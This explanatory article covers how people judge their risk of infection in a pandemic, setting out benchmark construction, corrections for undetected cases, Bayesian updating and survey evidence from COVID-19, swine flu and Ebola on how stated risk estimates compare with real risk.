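# How people judge their risk of infection in a pandemic, and how public information changes that judgement

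## What does it mean to judge the probability of infection, and when is the judgement correct?

Perceived infection risk is the probability people give when a researcher asks how likely they are to catch a disease within a stated period. In an epidemic of a new disease, people form this judgement mostly from news reports and official statements, because hardly anyone can observe the spread directly. The judgement may affect whether they travel, visit relatives or wear a mask. Researchers use surveys to collect people's estimates, compare them with the best available estimate of the real risk (the benchmark risk), and sometimes test whether a news item or an official figure changes the answers. Most of this research dates from the COVID-19 pandemic.

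It is hard to call an estimate of infection risk right or wrong. If a woman puts her chance of catching the virus by the end of June at 5%, she will either have caught it by then or not, and neither result matches 5%.

### Degrees of belief

Her 5% is a subjective probability, or degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic definition in terms of betting. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the prize. At 5%, her fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she catches the virus is five cents. She doesn't have to place the bet, and a large stake might well change how careful she is.

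Degrees of belief must also be consistent with each other. If she puts her probability of infection at 5% for the period up to June and 3% for the period up to August, she has made a mistake whether or not she is infected, because the period up to August includes the period up to June.

Coherence of this kind is a weak standard, because a person can be coherent and still believe something absurd. A more useful standard for a single person is how strongly the evidence available at the time supported the conclusion that she would catch the disease. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls this evidential probability. It doesn't depend on how confident anyone feels or on whether she is later infected. If the evidence supported an estimate of 5%, that estimate was good even if she fell ill the next morning. Some philosophers doubt that evidence ever determines such a number, and in practice it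 rarely determines one precisely.

The probability of infection is hard to judge partly because every person belongs to many groups with different risks. *Summarizing Data*, part of a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the example of an outbreak of shigellosis, a bowel infection. In a community of 1,000 people, 18 fall ill, each in a different household, which is 1.8%. Soon afterwards, 17 of the 68 other people in those households also fall ill, which is 25%. For someone who lives with a patient, 25% is the better starting point because it takes into account more of what she knows. Someone who knows nothing about her contacts has no better starting point than the community's 1.8%.

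A group's estimates can be tested against outcomes. If 1,000 people give an average estimate of 5% and about 50 of them catch the disease in the stated period, their average estimate was accurate. A stricter test is calibration, which requires that about one in ten of the people who said 10% catch it, and about one in a hundred of those who said 1%. Both tests can mislead, because an epidemic can change everyone's risk at once. If a new variant doubles infections in a month, the group's average will look too low even though nobody reasoned badly.

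### What the question has to specify

Infection risk is the probability that a person catches the disease within a stated period. Fatality risk is the probability of dying if infected. Multiplying the two gives the probability of catching the disease and dying of it. One group can have a lower infection risk than another but a higher fatality risk. The CDC's *Estimated COVID-19 Burden* (2022) puts infections between February 2020 and September 2021 at about 32 per 100 Americans aged 65 and over, compared with 55 per 100 aged 18 to 49. Dividing the agency's death rates by its infection rates gives a fatality risk of about 4% for the older group and 0.08% for the younger one. A pensioner can therefore consistently believe that she is unlikely to catch the virus and that she would be in grave danger if she did.

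People hold separate beliefs about their risks of infection, hospitalization and death. In *Perceived Risks of Infection, Hospitalization, and Death From COVID-19 at the Equator*, a survey in Ecuador and Kenya, respondents' answers about the three risks were only weakly related, so researchers cannot substitute one for another. If researchers ask only about "the risk from COVID-19", respondents have to choose which risk to judge.

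A second distinction is between incidence, the new cases that arise during a period, and prevalence, which includes everyone who has the disease at a given moment or during a given period, whenever they caught it. In the CDC course's example of 20 people, ten were ill at some point in the year, a prevalence of 50%, but six of them had fallen ill before the year began. The other four were new cases, an incidence of 22 per 100 people alive at mid-year. Incidence measures the risk of infection. Prevalence is indirectly relevant, as a guide to how many people one might catch the disease from, but it also depends on how long the illness lasts. If 1% of a population has a virus on any given day and each infection lasts ten days, about 3% of the population catches it every month.

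The period matters just as much. Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, imagines a newspaper report that women aged 60 have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. The statement has no meaning unless it gives a period. Almost any risk is close to zero over five minutes, and 2% would be far too high for the next week, high even for a year, and too low for the rest of the women's lives.

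Survey questions on COVID-19 have not always met this requirement. Participants in *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias* estimated the probability that they would be infected, but the question named no period, so one person may have had the next month in mind and another the rest of their life. *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, a study of several European countries, used the period "in the coming weeks". Respondents also estimated how many of 100 compatriots "are at risk of catching this coronavirus". This question needs a different benchmark from one about the respondent's own risk, and someone who took "at risk" literally could reasonably answer 100.

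The benchmark must also cover the same period as the question. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* asked Dutch respondents to estimate their chance of infection within the next year, then compared their answers with the roughly 5% of the population who had already had the virus. Most respondents plausibly underestimated their chance, since 45% put it at 1 in 1,000 or lower. But the 5% figure can't show how large the underestimate was, because their actual chance depended on how the virus spread over the following year.

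### Building a benchmark

Epidemiologists have to estimate the real infection risk. They usually start from confirmed cases, which are the infections that testing finds and the authorities report, and correct for the infections that testing misses. For example, if a country reports 2,000 confirmed cases per million people in one month and its testing finds one in four infections, there were 8,000 infections per million, and the average infection risk for that month was 0.8%. A reader who took the reported figure at face value would estimate 0.2%.

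The CDC estimated that one in four COVID-19 infections in the United States was reported from February 2020 to September 2021, with an uncertainty interval from one in 3.4 to one in 4.7. Infections go unreported because some infected people never have symptoms, others never seek a test, some tests come back falsely negative, and some positive results never reach the authorities. The share reported also changes over time. The CDC's *Estimated Disease Burden of COVID-19* (2020) put it at one in 7.7 for February to September 2020.

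Estimates also vary with the method used. Two scientists at the University of Washington (2021) estimated that as many as 60% of US infections had gone undetected by 7 March 2021, so testing had found at least one in 2.5. From the CDC's two figures, one would expect between one in 7.7 and one in four by that date, so much of the gap probably comes from method. The Washington model used deaths as well as case counts, while the CDC scaled up reported cases to allow for each way an infection can be missed.

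The largest shift came when testing rules changed. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant spread and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* covers the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador from December 2021 to May 2022. At first there were between one and three unreported infections for each reported one. After the province limited testing to high-risk people with symptoms and those who work with people at high risk, there were about 24. The same 2,000 confirmed cases per million would therefore mean very different things:

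| Setting from which the detection share comes | Share of infections detected | Monthly risk in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 2021 (Washington model) | 1 in 2.5 | 0.5% |
| United States, February 2020 to September 2021 (CDC) | 1 in 4 | 0.8% |
| United States, February to September 2020 (CDC) | 1 in 7.7 | 1.5% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, restricted testing | 1 in 25 | 5.0% |

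Even a single estimate of the share of infections detected can leave a wide range. For England in May and June 2020, *The local burden of disease during the first wave* estimates that 25% of infections were detected, with an interval from 13% to 58%. In the invented example, that interval would put the monthly risk between 0.3% and 1.5%. *Global seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies*, a review of surveys that tested blood for signs of past infection, found about 18 times as many infections as confirmed cases worldwide, with regional ratios from 6 to 602. The range is also wide for mpox. *Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men* combines antibody studies in this group, which imply that health authorities recorded between one in 5 and one in 50 infections.

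Undetected infections also make fatality figures based on confirmed cases too high. If the invented country records 40 deaths per million among its 2,000 confirmed cases, 2% of known patients have died, but only 0.5% of all 8,000 infected people have. The WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020) calls the first figure the case fatality ratio and the second the infection fatality ratio. In August 2020, crude estimates of the case fatality ratio ranged from under 0.1% to over 25% by country, while estimates of the infection fatality ratio were converging on around 0.5 to 1%. So a person who relies on the confirmed count will tend to underestimate how common the virus is and overestimate how deadly it is.

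Not every benchmark in the survey literature corrects for missed infections. In *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency*, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026) asked 5,000 adults in Japan in August 2023 to estimate their chance of infection over the next month. Japan had stopped counting every case that May and now relied on reports from selected clinics and hospitals. The researchers used the relation between the full count and those reports in earlier months to estimate new infections from mid-August to mid-September, then divided by the population to get 2.72%. This method estimates what the old official count would have been, so it leaves out the infections that count would have missed. If testing had found only half of all infections, the benchmark would be about 5.4%, and the 16.6% of respondents who chose "5% to less than 10%" would have been right on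 average instead of too high.

### From one month to three, and from the average to one person

Risks over successive months do not simply add up. To get through three months without infection a person has to escape it in each one, so in the invented example the chance of escaping is 0.992 × 0.992 × 0.992, and the three-month infection risk is

1 − (1 − 0.008)³ ≈ 2.4%.

When the monthly risk is this low, tripling it gives almost the same answer as the formula. But at 10% a month, adding up twelve months gives 120%, which is impossible, while the formula gives 72%.

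The formula holds only if the monthly risk is constant and the months are independent. In an epidemic, the risk is seldom constant. If it starts at 0.8% and doubles each month, the three-month risk is 5.5%; if it halves each month, the three-month risk is 1.4%. Independence means that escaping infection in one month does not change the chance of escaping it in the next. This fails when people differ in their risk, because people who rarely meet anyone make up a larger share of those still uninfected after the first month. In an extreme case, half a population runs a 20% risk each month and the other half runs none. The average risk in the first month is 10%, from which the formula gives a 72% risk over a year, but only about 47% of the population is infected by then.

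The simplest way to estimate one person's risk is to scale the average by her exposure. If she has half the average contact with infectious people, her risk is about 0.4% a month, or about 1.2% over three months. This assumes that she is as susceptible as everyone else and that risk is proportional to exposure, which is a fair approximation when the numbers are small. The average may also need adjusting for immunity. If a third of the population can no longer catch the virus, the average monthly risk for everyone else is 1.2% rather than 0.8%, and her risk at half the average exposure is 0.6%.

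### How evidence should change an estimate

New information arrives all the time in an outbreak, and Bayesian updating is the standard account of what to do with it. In words: start with how plausible a hypothesis seemed before the news, ask how much more likely the news would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and shift belief accordingly. As a formula, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

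P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E.

Another invented example applies the formula. Early in an outbreak, a new virus is either widespread in a town, with a monthly infection risk of 2%, or contained, with a risk of 0.1%. Anna thinks the two are equally likely. Ben, who remembers several false alarms, thinks there is only a 10% chance that the virus is widespread. Weighting the two risks by these probabilities, Anna estimates her monthly infection risk at 1.05% and Ben estimates his at 0.29%. Then a local patient who has not travelled tests positive. Both think the chance of such a report is 80% if the virus is widespread and 20% if it is contained. Anna's probability that the virus is widespread rises to 80% and Ben's to 31%, so their estimated infection risks rise to 1.6% and 0.7%.

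They have both updated correctly on the same news, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than two. After three more independent reports of equal weight, their estimates are 1.99% and 1.94%. Early disagreement like this comes from different starting estimates, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates, provided that people agree on what the evidence means. If Ben thinks the tests are unreliable, the gap will last longer.

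Philosophers disagree about whether Anna and Ben were both reasonable at the outset. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, orthodox Bayesians ask only that people's beliefs be coherent and that they update them by the rule, so both could be reasonable. At the other extreme, the Uniqueness Thesis holds that a given body of evidence permits exactly one degree of belief. In practice, people seldom have the same evidence, so a hospital porter and a novelist who works at home can give very different estimates of their risk in the same week without either having made a mistake.

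### Accurate averages, inaccurate people

The average of a group's judgements can match the benchmark even when no individual judgement does. If 92 people in a group of 100 put their monthly risk at zero and the other eight put it at 10%, the average is 0.8%, the benchmark in the invented example. But if all 100 face that risk, 92 have judged it too low and eight have judged it more than ten times too high. The CDC course illustrates the general point with the smoking habits of 200 students. Their mean is 5.4 cigarettes a day, which describes hardly any of them, because 142 do not smoke and the other 58 average 18.5.

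Answers about COVID-19 are similarly lopsided. Americans surveyed in March 2020 for *Know your epidemic, know your response* put their chance of dying if infected at 14% on average, although 23.6% said zero and another 39.6% said 10% or less. In Japan, Chiba and colleagues found that 13.9% of respondents chose the lowest category, under 0.001%, and 22.2% chose 10% or above.

People's risks differ, so a spread of answers does not by itself prove error. Ten per cent in a month might be about right for a nurse on a crowded ward. The lowest category is harder to defend. With an average risk of 2.72%, it would be correct only for someone with less than 1/2,700 of the average exposure.

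## How close do people's estimates come to the real risk?

In surveys from the spring of 2020, Americans' average estimates of their infection risk ranged from 21% to 62%. By 31 May, 0.5% of the population had a confirmed infection. Comparing the estimates with that figure exaggerates the error, because confirmed cases undercount infections and several of the surveys asked about a risk that can't be checked against case counts.

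A fairer benchmark for that spring is the average American's infection risk over the three months from mid-March, which was somewhere around 4% to 8%. *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors* (Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues, 2021) cites 1,786,683 confirmed cases by the end of May. If testing found one infection in 7.7, as the CDC estimated for February to September 2020, about 4% of Americans had caught the virus by then. Blood samples from dialysis patients imply that 8.3% of American adults had caught it by the end of July, according to Brookings' *How misinformation is distorting COVID policies and behaviors*.

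### American estimates in spring 2020

The survey that best fits this benchmark comes from the Understanding America Study, a panel that researchers at the University of Southern California recruit by writing to random addresses. Bruine de Bruin and Bennett (2020), in *Relationships Between Initial COVID-19 Risk Perceptions and Protective Health Behaviors*, analysed the answers of 6,684 members, 79% of those invited. Each estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would "get the coronavirus in the next three months". The median was 5% among people who answered on 10 to 12 March 2020, and 10% among those who answered between 13 March, when the White House declared a national emergency, and the end of the month. The early median falls inside the range of 4% to 8% and the late one slightly above it, so the typical respondent was roughly right.

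The main finding is that respondents' estimates varied widely. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 21%. About a quarter of respondents said more than 39%, and another quarter said 1% or less. For anyone with average exposure, estimates in both groups were wrong by a factor of four or more.

It is hard to call even the high estimates unreasonable given the evidence at the time. *Know your epidemic, know your response* reports that new infections in the United States were more than doubling every three days in the week of 10 to 16 March. At that pace, one infection becomes a billion in three months. Any forecast therefore depended on how soon and how sharply people would cut their contacts, which nobody knew in mid-March.

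In *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020) found a much higher average estimate at almost the same time. They surveyed 1,591 Americans between 11 and 16 March through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Respondents put their own risk of infection at 43% on average, and thought the average American's risk was even higher. Most were students, and the median age was 30.

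Whether 43% was too high depends on the period the question covered, and Wise and colleagues don't report one. The estimate would be at least five times too high for three months, but somewhat too low for the period to September 2021, when the CDC's figure was 55 infections per 100 people aged 18 to 49. News reports in March suggested that up to 80% of the population might catch the virus, so a respondent who had read them could have thought 43% was a low estimate.

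The question behind the largest American sample also failed to specify a time period. Nexoid, a British software company, ran an online calculator that estimated people's chances of surviving the pandemic and asked users how likely they were to get COVID-19. Among 24,547 American users between 29 March and 20 April, the mean answer was 33.2%. Users chose from ten bands, each ten percentage points wide, and the analysis counted every answer as the midpoint of its band. Someone who thought their risk was 0.1% was therefore counted as 5%, which was also the lowest possible mean. Users of a survival calculator were probably also more worried than most people.

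Bundorf and colleagues found the highest average estimates, which are also the best-supported overestimates. Between 7 and 26 May 2020, 1,222 adults completed their survey, and the researchers analysed the 1,127 who reported living under a stay-at-home order. Respondents estimated their chance of catching the virus during each of five activities. The averages ranged from 40% for grocery shopping to 62% for shared transport such as buses and flights, and the average for eating in a restaurant was 51%.

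Bundorf and colleagues compared these answers with the 0.5% of Americans who had a confirmed infection. This is a poor comparison because that figure covers everyone who had ever tested positive, whatever they had been doing, and leaves out undetected infections. Even after correcting for these problems, the answers are far too high. About 4% of Americans had caught the virus from any source by the end of May, including undetected infections. If 40% was the risk of one shopping trip, a person who shopped once a week would have had a 92% chance of infection within five weeks (1 − 0.6⁵).

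Two features of the survey may have raised the averages. Only about one in ten of the people contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. For each activity, between 15% and 30% of the answers clustered around 50%, which some people may answer when they have no estimate. Neither feature seems enough to explain an average of 40% when the risk was a few per cent.

### Low estimates in the Netherlands, both extremes in Japan

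Dutch answers from the same summer were quite different from those in the American surveys. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* reports a survey of 3,600 homeowners in June and July 2020, after the first wave. Only 35% of respondents put their one-year infection risk above 1 in 1,000. They chose from six answers on a logarithmic scale, from less than 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 10. The many small numbers on that scale probably explain some of the difference.

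The researchers compared these answers with past infections, but a rough calculation for the year ahead also suggests that many were too low. On 18 June, when the survey began, the Netherlands reported 83 new infections, down from a peak of 1,394 in April. At 83 a day, confirmed cases would reach about 1.7 per 1,000 people in a year. But testing had found only about one infection in 18 during the first wave, and at that detection rate the annual risk would be about 3%. An answer of 1 in 1,000 was therefore too low for the average person unless the epidemic shrank further, though it could have been right for someone who rarely left home.

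Many people in Japan overestimated their risk of infection, and many others underestimated it. Between 22 and 27 February 2023, late in the country's eighth wave, Chiba, Nakata and colleagues (*COVID-19 Risk Perceptions in Japan*, 2024) asked 40,000 adults about their chance of infection within the next month. Half of them (50.2%) said 5% or more, and a third said 10% or more, while 17.7% chose the lowest category, under 0.001%. Confirmed cases over the following month came to 0.20% of the population.

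Here the question and the benchmark both cover a person's risk over one month, but the benchmark leaves out infections that testing missed. If testing found between one in four and one in 7.7 infections, the CDC's estimates for the United States, the real risk was 0.8% to 1.5%. An estimate of 5% would be right only if testing found one in 25, the share in Newfoundland and Labrador after the province restricted testing. Japan still kept a full count of cases at the time, so a share that low is unlikely. Even if testing did find only one in 25, the third of respondents who said 10% or more overestimated their risk, unless their own exposure was well above average.

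Based on confirmed cases alone, the average risk was at least 200 times higher than the estimates of the 17.7% who answered under 0.001%, and counting undetected infections widens that gap. Correcting for undetected cases weakens most findings of overestimation in this literature and strengthens every finding of underestimation. In Japan, some respondents still overestimated the risk and others underestimated it after this correction. Even if every answer from 0.1% up to 5% counts as accurate, fewer than three in ten respondents gave an accurate answer.

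Chiba, Nakata and colleagues also checked whether the answer options had produced the result. In April 2023 they gave different sets of options to five groups, totalling 10,010 people. The share who put their risk above 1% varied from 51% to 79%, and the share who put it below 0.1% varied from 20% to 30%. The options therefore affected how common each error was, but both errors occurred in every group.

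| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answers | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruine de Bruin and Bennett | 10–31 March 2020; 6,684 US adults | Own risk, next three months | Median 5% early, 10% late; mean 21% | About 4% to 8% |
| Wise and colleagues | 11–16 March 2020; 1,591 US Prolific users | Own risk, no period reported | Mean 43% | None without a period |
| Nexoid calculator | 29 March–20 April 2020; 24,547 US users | Own risk, no period | Mean 33.2% | None without a period |
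| Bundorf and colleagues | 7–26 May 2020; 1,127 US adults under stay-at-home orders | Risk while doing an activity | Means 40% to 62% | About 4% infected since the start, from all sources |
| Dutch survey | June–July 2020; 3,600 homeowners | Own risk, next year | 45% said 1 in 1,000 or lower | 0.17% to 3%, had infections stayed at their June level |
| Chiba and colleagues | 22–27 February 2023; 40,000 adults in Japan | Own risk, next month | 50.2% said 5% or more; 17.7% said under 0.001% | 0.20% confirmed; perhaps 0.8% to 1.5% in all |

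### Who is more at risk, and where

People may misjudge the size of a risk and still know who faces more of it. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that their respondents did know this, because differences between groups often ran in the right direction. Hispanic respondents gave higher estimates than white respondents, which matched the course of the epidemic. People in counties with more cases also tended to give higher estimates. A county at the 75th percentile for confirmed cases had 2.24 more cases per 1,000 residents than one at the 25th, and this difference was associated with a rise of 11 percentage points in the perceived risk of eating in a restaurant. That rise is equivalent to 110 per 1,000, far more than the difference in cases, though the estimates are imprecise.

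Other surveys give weaker evidence that people in harder-hit places estimate a higher risk. In March 2020, residents of the five worst-hit American states gave a mean estimate of 22%, against 21% elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. Wise and colleagues found no effect of location. Nexoid's users averaged 33% in the states with the fewest cases and 36% in those with the most, but these were total counts, which partly reflect state population. In the Dutch survey, perceived infection risk was only weakly related to the local rate of positive tests, and the link faded once the researchers allowed for whether respondents or people close to them had caught the virus.

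Japanese respondents did better on age. Younger adults faced the higher infection risk and older adults by far the higher fatality risk, and the answers reflected both patterns:

| Age group | Confirmed infections in one month | Said infection risk was 10% or more | Deaths per confirmed case | Said fatality risk was 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20s–30s | 0.261% | 40.0% | 0.002% | 15.7% |
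| 40s–50s | 0.209% | 36.3% | 0.015% | 17.8% |
| 60 and over | 0.148% | 27.1% | 0.997% | 24.0% |

People's estimates of their fatality risk rise with age, as the real risk does, but far too little. Confirmed patients over 60 were about 500 times as likely to die as those in their twenties and thirties, yet people over 60 were only about one and a half times as likely to put their fatality risk at 10% or more. In the American panel of March 2020, respondents aged 65 and over put their fatality risk at 23% on average and younger ones put it at 13%. The CDC's later figures imply that the real risk was about fifty times as high for the over-65s as for people aged 18 to 49.

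Some apparent underestimates of fatality risk in Japan may be correct. Among adults in their twenties and thirties, 32.1% chose the lowest category, under 0.001%, while the fatality rate among confirmed cases was 0.002%. If testing missed more than half of all infections in this age group, the true fatality risk was below 0.001% and these respondents chose the right category.

The American evidence on age and infection risk is less consistent. In the Understanding America Study, people aged 65 and over gave a lower mean estimate of their risk than younger people (17.5% against 22.2%), which agrees with the CDC's later estimates of who caught the virus. Bundorf and colleagues found that estimates did not rise with age, and treated this as an error because older adults had much higher rates of recorded infection at the time. But when tests are scarce, they tend to go to people who are seriously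 ill, so the records may have overstated how common infection was among older people. In the survey by Wise and colleagues, younger participants rated their risk of infection lower than older participants did, contrary to the CDC's estimates.

Women gave higher estimates than men in Bundorf and colleagues' survey, Nexoid's (34.7% against 31.7%) and the Japanese survey of February 2023. In the March panel, men's mean estimate was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bundorf and colleagues regard men's lower estimates as a mistake, citing evidence that men ran a higher risk of both infection and a bad outcome.

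In March 2020, panel members with a college degree put their infection risk at 24.6% on average, compared with 19.5% for those without one. Graduates put their fatality risk at 10.5%, compared with 17.6% for non-graduates. This was closer to the fatality benchmark of around 0.5% to 1%, but graduates' average estimate for infection was further from the real risk. In Japan, graduates were less likely to choose either extreme for infection risk, which suggests somewhat better judgement.

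In the March panel, some groups' estimates were also in the wrong order. African American respondents put their risk of infection at 15.4% on average and white respondents at 22.0%, but the epidemic went on to hit Black Americans harder. People with below-median incomes gave an average of 18.8% and those with higher incomes 24.0%, although low-paid work often required contact with other people, as Wise and colleagues point out. By May, Black respondents in the survey by Bundorf and colleagues reported higher risks than white respondents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. People may have learned who was in danger as the epidemic went on, but two surveys that used different questions aren't enough to show that.

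Repeated surveys also test relative judgement. In March 2020, Wise and colleagues questioned 375 of their respondents again after five days, and these people gave higher estimates than before, in line with the spread of the virus. Three years later in Japan, estimates did not keep up with the risk. The benchmark rose almost fourteenfold, from 0.20% in February 2023 to 2.72% for the August survey by Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues, but the share of respondents who put their risk at 10% or more fell from 33.3% to 22.2%. The share in the lowest category also fell, from 17.7% to 13.9%, so answers had become less extreme.

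### How many infected people need a hospital

People's estimates of their own future risk may seem wrong because they know something about their exposure or because the epidemic takes an unexpected turn. Neither explanation applies to a survey question about what percentage of infected people had needed to go to hospital. The polling company Gallup asked American adults this question in December 2020 for the investment firm Franklin Templeton. Brookings reports that 35% said at least half, and only 18% gave an answer between 1% and 5%, the range that the researchers judged correct.

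This is an overestimate whether or not undetected cases are counted. Including them gives a hospitalisation rate of 1.7% using the dialysis samples and 4.5% using a CDC model. Dividing reported hospitalisations by confirmed cases alone gives about 4%. If half of the infected had needed a hospital, the 27 million infections that the dialysis samples imply by July 2020 would have produced more than 13 million patients, rather than the actual 470,000 or so.

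Of the respondents who solved both items of a short numeracy test, 34% gave a correct answer on hospitalisation, about twice the overall share. Answers also differed by political party, but neither party was more accurate on both questions. Republicans were more often correct on hospitalisation (26% against 10% of Democrats), and fewer of them said that half or more of infected people needed a hospital (28% against 41%). Democrats did better on a question about flu deaths. In September, 13% of them wrongly believed that flu had killed more people than COVID-19 that year, compared with 41% of Republicans.

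Respondents also overestimated the share of COVID-19 deaths among people aged 24 and under, putting it at about 8% on average when it was 0.1%. These errors concern the severity of the disease rather than the risk of infection, but they show that people still made large overestimates after nine months of heavy coverage, even though reasonably good figures existed.

### Swine flu and Ebola

Surveys from the 2009 influenza pandemic found little sign of exaggerated fear. For *Factors Affecting the Acceptance of Pandemic Influenza A H1N1 Vaccine*, Beattie, Palmer and colleagues (2012) surveyed 199 police employees in the English West Midlands between December 2009 and February 2010. Half rated their chance of catching swine flu as low and 12% as high, and 70% thought the media had overstated the threat. In September and October 2009, 53% of 627 people interviewed in shopping malls also rated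 their risk as low or very low.

The police employees' answers are weak evidence that people underestimated their risk of swine flu. Although 14% said they had already had it, they had diagnosed themselves, and people who have just recovered from a flu have good reason to think they won't catch it again soon. Verbal answers are also hard to translate into percentages. In the Dutch survey on COVID-19, 45% of respondents put their risk at 1 in 1,000 or lower, but only 27% called infection unlikely or very unlikely. Some respondents must therefore have considered a risk of 1 in 1,000 or lower neither likely nor unlikely. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) collected numerical estimates for swine flu in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, mainly to test whether a finer scale below 1% improves the answers.

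The same difficulty affects work on Ebola in Sierra Leone, where the danger was far greater. For *Risk perception during the 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone*, Winters, Jalloh and colleagues (2020) used three national surveys conducted between August and December 2014, with about 7,000 respondents in total. They measured perceived risk on a verbal scale and grouped the answers into two categories, one of them "no risk". This is enough to study who felt at risk, but it gives no numerical estimate to compare with the real risk.

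Better evidence exists for Americans, who watched Ebola mostly from a distance. Fischhoff, Wong-Parodi and colleagues (2017), in *Public Understanding of Ebola Risks*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,447 US residents early in 2015. Ebola had been the most widely followed news story in the country in October 2014, and much of the coverage was chaotic. Wherever they could, the researchers asked for answers precise enough to compare with scientific estimates, such as the death toll to date and the probability of dying once ill. They found the judgements generally consistent with scientific knowledge. Women saw the risk to the population as higher than men did, and better educated and wealthier people saw it as lower. These traits had only weak and inconsistent links to people's judgements of their own risk.

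This is the clearest evidence that the public does not always exaggerate the danger of a frightening new disease. But the task was easier than the one Americans faced in March 2020, because people can look up a death toll in a newspaper, while they have to forecast the risk of infection over the next three months. The respondents had also had months to learn.

Surveys taken during the outbreak suggest that people judged the risk less well. Rübsamen, Castell and colleagues (2015), in *Ebola Risk Perception in Germany, 2014*, judged knowledge of the actual risks to be poor. Kelly, Squiers and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptions and plans for prevention of Ebola*, surveyed 1,018 American adults in 2014. Most felt at little risk, and 19% expected the disease to spread to the United States, but 52% intended to take precautions such as avoiding public transport. Some people evidently planned precautions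 despite thinking they were unlikely to be infected, perhaps because Ebola so often kills.

The severity of a disease may also affect how likely people think they are to catch it. RAND's *How the Public Perceives Ebola Risk in the United States* (2015) offers two possible reasons why people with more scientific training estimated Ebola risk differently from other Americans. They may have known more about how rare the disease was outside Africa, or they may have judged the chance of catching it separately from how terrible it would be, while others let its severity influence their estimate of that chance. If the second explanation is right, some stated infection risks are too high because they include dread of the disease, and a more accurate case count would correct only part of the error.

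## Do the percentages people state in surveys reflect what they believe?

Comparing a stated percentage with a benchmark makes sense only if the percentage measures what the respondent believes. A large survey in *Which Beliefs?* (Heffetz and Ishai, 2021) gives strong reason to doubt that it does. The survey asked Americans to predict infections in their state, first as a number of cases and then as an average chance of infection. Both answers should have implied the same number of cases, but on average the second implied 79 times as many as the first.

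### The same prediction as a count and as a chance

Heffetz and Ishai ran their survey every day from 24 March to 24 August 2020. They collected 13,880 usable responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents came from every US state but were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

Respondents estimated how many people in their state had caught the virus so far and how many would have caught it a month later. The difference between the two estimates is the respondent's case perception for the coming month. On a later page, respondents stated the average chance that a person in their state would be infected in the next month. From June, they also ticked which of nine private precautions they had taken in the past week, such as washing their hands more often or sanitising groceries.

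The predicted cases and the average chance are the same quantity in different units. If someone expects 2,000 of a state's million inhabitants to catch the virus next month, she must put the average inhabitant's chance at 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%. This holds however unequally the risk is spread, because the expected number of infections is the sum of everyone's individual probabilities. For N inhabitants with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

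expected infections / N = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N = average chance of infection.

The two answers could reasonably differ if a respondent reported the most likely number of cases and left out worse possibilities. Suppose she thinks 0.1% of the state will probably be infected but fears a much worse outbreak. For her average chance of infection to reach 7.9%, or 79 times that figure, she would have to believe there was about an 8% chance that everyone in the state would catch the virus within a month.

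Respondents' estimates of case numbers varied with the official counts over time and across states, but were 49% too low for cumulative cases and 52% too low for new cases in the next month. The correlation between estimated and official cumulative cases was 0.41, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

The stated chances had a correlation of only 0.13 with the case perceptions. The stated chance was higher than the case perception in 96% of responses, so a few extreme answers can't explain the gap. When one question directly followed the other, the gap shrank to about 0.7 of its usual size but was still more than fiftyfold.

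Respondents' estimates of case numbers were close only to the number of confirmed cases, although the question asked about all infections and warned that the number might differ from the official one. Their estimates of actual infections were on average 17% lower than their own estimates of confirmed cases, so they made no allowance for infections that testing missed. The case estimates therefore don't show that people knew the risk when they thought about cases and misjudged it when they thought about chances.

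If testing found one infection in 7.7, as the CDC estimated for most of this period, the number of cases people predicted implied a risk about one-sixteenth of the real one, while the chances they stated were about five times the real risk. The same people gave both answers in a survey that took most of them about five minutes. Heffetz and Ishai averaged on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of very high answers.

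### What happened when the wording changed

The survey let respondents enter predicted cases as a number or as a percentage of the state's population, and the screen displayed both as they typed. The 8% who typed a percentage predicted about 2.4 times the official count of new cases, while the 92% who typed a number predicted less than half of it. Both groups gave nearly identical chances of infection, so the gap between those chances and predicted cases was 14-fold for those who typed a percentage and 92-fold for those who typed a number. Respondents chose the format themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

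Heffetz and Ishai therefore ran a second survey of 1,530 Americans in February and March 2021, with a case question that looked more like the risk question. They asked what percentage of the state's population would be infected in the next month, provided one box for the answer and no longer displayed the population. The ranges in the table come from comparing the two questions in two ways, first between people who had not yet seen the other question and then between each person's own answers.

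| Measure | Original wording, 2020 | Reworded case question, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted new cases, relative to the official count | About half | 16 to 23 times |
| Stated average chance, relative to predicted cases | 79 times | 1.3 to 2.9 times |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of predicted cases with precautions | 0.02 | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Correlation of stated chance with precautions | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.22 |

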